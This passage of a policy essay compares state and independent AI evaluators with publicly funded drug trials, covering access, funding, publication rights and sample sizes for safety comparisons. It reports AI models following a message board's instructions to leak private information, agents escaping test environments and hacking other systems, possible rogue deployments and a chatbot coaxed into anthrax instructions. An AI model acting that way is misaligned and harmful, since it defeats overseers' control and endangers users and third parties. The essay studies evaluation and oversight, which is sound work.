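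National interest is therefore a weak objection to the finding that DeepSeek was behind. It is a stronger objection to Lutnick's use of the report, and strongest against the choice of what to compare. These evaluations use American models as the standard of comparison, so a company deciding between OpenAI and Anthropic learns little from them about which is safer, and a developer's claim about its own American model can go unchallenged however well CAISI does the work. In late 2024, however, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

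### Why agreement is hard to read

Drug companies want their products to look both effective and safe, so a public trial that finds a drug weaker or more harmful than its maker claimed is clearly a correction. AI developers have more mixed motives, because a model that can break into a hardened network is both frightening and impressive as a product. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the model as the smartest and best aligned in the world and advertised a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test that OpenAI had built. When UK AISI backed the "Critical" rating, it supported both a safety warning and a selling point, whether or not it meant to.

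OpenAI responded to the rating by encrypting stored versions of the model, tightening access, pausing internal work that did not meet the new rules, and limiting the release, as Fortune (2026) reported. A developer that only wanted to boast could have published the scores without these restrictions, so it would be too cynical to treat the rating as advertising.

Still, agreement about danger is weak evidence that a state evaluator can detect a developer's false claims, because the developer had already disclosed the danger. Agreement about monitorability is weak evidence for the same reason, since OpenAI had published an unflattering result about its own model. By contrast, OpenAI could only gain from people believing that Astra stays within its authorised scope, and UK AISI's findings differed most clearly from OpenAI's on that claim. One case is too few to establish a pattern, but state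 evaluators with limited time would probably learn more by testing claims that benefit the developer than by confirming that a model is powerful.

If a state tester finds a model less capable than its developer did, the developer may have exaggerated, or the tester may have put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

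### What a head-to-head safety test would need

None of these tests was designed to rank competing models by how safely they behave. A trial that ranked them this way would need several features of the better drug trials.

State testers would have to name the models they test and choose versions that people can use. A report that an unnamed "model A" failed twice as often as "model B" may help researchers, but it cannot overturn a ranking, because buyers can't tell which product to avoid. Heres and colleagues hid the drugs' names from the people scoring the abstracts, then told readers which drug was which. Graders of AI transcripts could likewise see only coded names until they had finished.

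The testers would also have to choose the primary outcome before seeing any results. In one test, OpenAI used a message board to try to tempt models into disclosing private information and other misconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions 52 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI reports that it had "repeatedly revised" this test to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Revising a test this way is sensible for discovering a problem but makes the test a poor way to rank models, because if one model's failures guided the revisions, that model will look worse than the rest.

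Equal elicitation is difficult because models may need different tools or instructions to show what they can do. Giving them all the same prompts, tools and budget could therefore be unfair, like comparing drugs by giving every patient 10 mg of whichever one they were assigned. A better rule would let each developer propose a setup within the same spending limit. The state evaluator would check the setup, which could not change once the test began. Results at several budgets would show whether the ranking changes as the limit rises. The usual safeguards should be on in tests of everyday safety and off in tests of underlying ability. These are separate outcomes, and a model that beats another on one could easily lose on the other.

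Each version would have to stay unchanged for the length of the trial. Developers update models often, and OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it launched. The two versions of Mythos Preview show why such updates could matter. Testers should record exactly which version they tested, and the developer should keep it available so that others can repeat the work.

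The trial would need to be large, because failures are rare in the situations that matter most. Suppose the primary outcome is whether a model complies with a harmful request, and that one model does so 2 percent of the time and another 3 percent. The number of prompts needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to 80 percent power. With 0.02 and 0.03 the formula gives about 3,800 prompts per model. With 500, roughly the size of each part of UK AISI's supply-chain test, the power would be only about 17 percent. Five hundred runs were plenty to tell 12 percent from 0.4 percent, but most comparisons between good models will be closer than that.

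This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, and they seldom are. Testers often write one scenario and then vary the wording, and a model that fails one variant tends to fail the others. If each scenario has m variants and the correlation between their results is r, the required number of prompts is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and each model needs about 10,700 prompts. Giving both models the same prompts can recover some precision, because neither model then gets a harder set.

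Comparing more models requires more prompts per model, just as comparing more drugs required more patients in ALLHAT and CATIE. With four models and a Bonferroni correction for the six pairwise comparisons, each model needs about 5,900 independent prompts instead of 3,800. A developer might instead want to show that its new model is no less safe than the old one. If both models fail 2 percent of the time, it takes about 3,100 prompts each to rule out that the new one fails at least one percentage point more often, and someone has to justify the one-point margin.

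Numbers like these are manageable for short conversations that a program can score, but much harder to reach for long tasks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 3,800 runs would cost about $640,000, less than 2 percent of the $35 million that Oostrom gives for an average late-stage drug trial. But all 3,800 runs would use the same network, which took UK AISI five months to build.

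## Who grants access, pays and publishes when AI models are tested

Testing an AI model thousands of times costs little compared with drug research. It is harder for evaluators to get access to the model and stay free to publish the results. Six points are useful for comparing evaluators: who chooses the question, who supplies the product, who pays, who may publish, who can compel a test, and what happens after a bad result.

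### What the drug trials' funders controlled

Even ALLHAT and CATIE would not score perfectly. NHLBI and NIMH decided to fund the comparisons, but Pfizer reportedly paid to have doxazosin included in ALLHAT, and both trials used donated drugs and had investigators with industry ties. Neither institute could change a drug's label or require doctors to prescribe anything.

Publicly funded drug researchers were in a much stronger position on supply and publication than state testers of AI models are. The drugs were on sale, so if a company had refused to donate one, the government could have bought it. Pfizer also could not stop the publication of ALLHAT's results.

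A realistic standard for AI testing therefore allows donated products and some company money, and doesn't require the evaluator to punish anyone. But the evaluator needs a supply of the product that the maker can't cut off, and control over its own data and reports. The table compares the two drug institutes with UK AISI, CAISI and the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models.

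| | NHLBI and NIMH | UK AISI | CAISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question | The institutes and their investigators | The institute | The agency, under White House direction | The Commission, within the AI Act |
| Supplies the product | Makers donated drugs that were also on sale | Developers, if they agree, before release | Developers, if they agree, before release | Developers, on demand |
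| Pays | Mostly the US government | The UK government | The US government | The EU |
| May publish | The institutes and investigators | The institute, which keeps much private | The US government | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Can compel a test | No, and had no need to | No | No | Yes |
| After a bad result | Advice to doctors | Advice to developers and government | Other officials can restrict a model | Fines and limits on sale |

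### What a tester can do without permission

Once a developer releases a model, a state evaluator can open an account and test it like any other customer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the evaluator can download them and run the model on its own computers. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help.

Some tests of a closed model require more access than an ordinary account provides. UK AISI ran its hardest hacking test with the models' cyber safeguards turned off, which customers can't do. OpenAI has given outside testers models with fewer safeguards and direct access to a model's written reasoning, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Drug trials don't have this problem, because a capsule from a pharmacy contains the whole drug.

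State evaluators therefore wouldn't need any developer's permission to compare how often released models comply with harmful requests. They would need it to test a model before release, or to measure what a closed model can do with its safeguards off. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has warned that repeating a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

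Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even access shortly before release may come too late. A test of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the risk also comes from how a company monitors the models it uses internally, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. The argument is convincing for accidents inside a company, but it matters less for a claim like "our new model refuses more harmful requests", which concerns the product people can buy.

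### UK AISI depends on goodwill

UK AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money (about $480 million), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure may cover several years, so the difference in annual funding is probably smaller. UK AISI's weakness is pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

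The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers aren't told how developers train their leading models. Companies have still given it a lot of access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses which risks to test. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this choice as part of the institute's independence and says it concentrates on the risks with the greatest potential for harm. The paper also says the science is too young for the institute's tests to certify a model as safe. A company therefore can't fairly present a UK AISI test as official approval.

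Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. That is a higher standard than ALLHAT's steering committee met. Some company money reaches the Alignment Project, a research programme connected to the institute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the project as government-funded research into risks such as loss of control, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also backed it. The project gives grants to outside researchers and does not pay for tests of the companies' models, so their backing is less of a conflict than Pfizer's contribution to ALLHAT.

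UK AISI hasn't always named the models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for models identified only by colour. By 2026 it was naming OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its main reports. But when its staff showed reporters how they had got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, The New York Times agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

The institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. If it has published nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether it never tested the model, found no problem, or found a problem and told only the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, said companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. This makes the models safer, but fixing a flaw in private doesn't correct what the company has told the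 public.

### CAISI and the powers around it

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department, whose standards agency houses CAISI, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

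A developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test after seeing the Commerce Department take a rival's best models off the market for 19 days. In that sense the US government has more power over AI companies than NHLBI had over Pfizer. But a withdrawal can correct a developer's claim only if the public can see what the government tested and how the model did.

In early November the government was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether two companies with similar results would get the same treatment.

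The AI Security Institute estimates that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report, and that the most thorough tests, in which experts attack the model by hand, can take several weeks. A tester with the full 30 days could therefore do more than a quick check if it had built the tests beforehand.

### What the European Commission can force

The European Commission can test AI models without their providers' consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its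 source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such testing because the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest at the stage of development where Apollo says outside testers are most needed.

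The Commission's job is also closer to the FDA's than to NHLBI's. It checks whether a provider has met the law's requirements, and two providers can both meet them even if one sells a much safer model. The Commission could use its powers to get the access needed for a head-to-head test, but the law does not require it to rank providers' models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Non-state evaluators have recently gained access to information that UK AISI's researchers do not get. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance. According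 to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides what falls within those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major report after that announcement, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this report it could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes. The difference may be because the work began in August.

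METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The equivalent in ALLHAT would have been for the investigators to publish their conclusion with a list of the results Pfizer had removed. Readers would have known how much was missing, but they couldn't have checked whether the conclusion was right.

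METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free computing from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took METR the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, cannot remove its examiners. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The point about authority is more serious, because METR could manage these ties with ordinary conflict-of-interest rules but can't give itself a legal right to stay.

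Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that the company keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms it has not worked with before, while those firms learn how its models work. Its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of Accenture. The Next Web reported in September that Anthropic was paying the firm and had acknowledged in its announcement that this was not how the system should work.

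### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results its developers want. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, because a consultant who reports mainly to the company is a poor check on what the company tells the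 public.

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. The table gives more specific terms for two assessors, with METR's terms at Anthropic and OpenAI's standard 2025 contract for comparison.

| Evaluator | What the company can remove or ask to remove | What the evaluator can tell the public about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 report | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
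| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
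| OpenAI's outside testers in 2025 | Anything, since OpenAI had to approve publication in writing | Little without approval, since the contract terms were confidential too |

The new agreements clearly improve on the 2025 contract, which also counted the testers' own work as OpenAI's confidential information. They still leave OpenAI with a lot of control. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access during the six-week pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, must approve its staff, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

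Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over the use of the evidence most likely to surprise it.

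Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

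The limits may already be affecting the work. In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo could at least disclose the change publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

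### Auditors that companies have promised or must hire

AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply.

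An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It was the first US state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A company that must have an audit can't avoid scrutiny by refusing access, but it may still be able to pick a friendly auditor. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. An auditing firm that earns much of its income from one developer would not meet that standard, even if it owned no shares. An audit also differs from a head-to-head trial, because an auditor may confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without finding out whether a rival's model behaves better.

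### The case for the state

State evaluators can run comparisons that no developer has reason to pay for. A company that pays to have its model tested against a rival's may end up funding good publicity for the rival. UK AISI doesn't face that risk, and has already compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

A publicly funded institute's staff can draw on secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private evaluator would struggle to get. The institute also doesn't rely on the company it is testing for future contracts. This matters more than its staff's good intentions, because an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to soften a report even if nobody asks.

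There is some evidence that this independence works in practice. UK AISI's supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra, done in cooperation with OpenAI, produced a result that was awkward for the company, and OpenAI published part of it in its system card.

But evaluators can be financially independent without public funding, as METR and Transluce are by refusing payment. The Astra result also came from a developer that had agreed to cooperate, and one such case can't show what would happen if a state evaluator's findings threatened an important launch.

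### The case against, and what can be said in reply

The main weakness of UK AISI and CAISI is that they depend on developers' consent. If UK AISI published a damaging report a week before a launch, the developer could refuse to supply its next model early, and the institute could not compel it to. Staff at the institute know this, so they have a reason to be tactful even without a threat. NHLBI did not face this problem when it tested amlodipine.

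Evaluators who need developers' consent can still publish critical findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all volunteered for the review in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and had to approve the release of their non-public information. METR still concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run outside the company's control. A state evaluator could also announce every refusal of access, as Transluce plans to do. If a developer refuses, the evaluator can still test the released model, but testing a closed model with its safeguards off would require a legal right of access, like the European Commission's.

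Secrecy is harder to defend when it protects a company's commercial interests than when it protects the public. UK AISI has a good reason not to publish a method for getting anthrax instructions out of a chatbot, but much less reason to hide which model failed once the developer has had time to fix the problem. An institute can publish the model's name, the failure rate and the date without the method. It could also state in each report what it removed and at whose request. METR has managed to do this from inside Anthropic, where it has far less power than a government.

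Political control is a more serious objection, especially for CAISI. The DeepSeek evaluations showed that politicians can choose its targets and use its results. An administration that wants a domestic company to succeed could delay an unfavorable result or never order the test. British ministers who want AI companies to invest in the country could be similarly tempted.

NHLBI and NIMH also belonged to a government with an interest in the result. Their trials fixed the main outcome in advance, so later researchers could compare the investigators' claims with their plans. State evaluators could adopt the same rule without a new law. CAISI would be much harder to influence if it published its test plans before seeing a model, but the secrecy around the June framework suggests it is moving in the opposite direction. Having evaluators in several countries also helps, though less when the governments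 are allies with similar commercial interests.

People used to drug trials may think AI models are replaced too quickly to test. OpenAI released three leading models between July and November 2026, whereas the ALLHAT drug trial ran for eight years. By the end of even a one-year safety trial, most users would have stopped using the model being tested.

Tests of AI models can be much faster than drug trials because they don't require following patients for five years to see who has a heart attack. UK AISI published its comparison of Astra with earlier models well before Astra's successor came out. A good test takes longer to build than to run, but it can be reused on later models. UK AISI has used Zero Energy on three OpenAI models, though the last two succeeded so reliably that the test may soon be too easy to tell new models apart.
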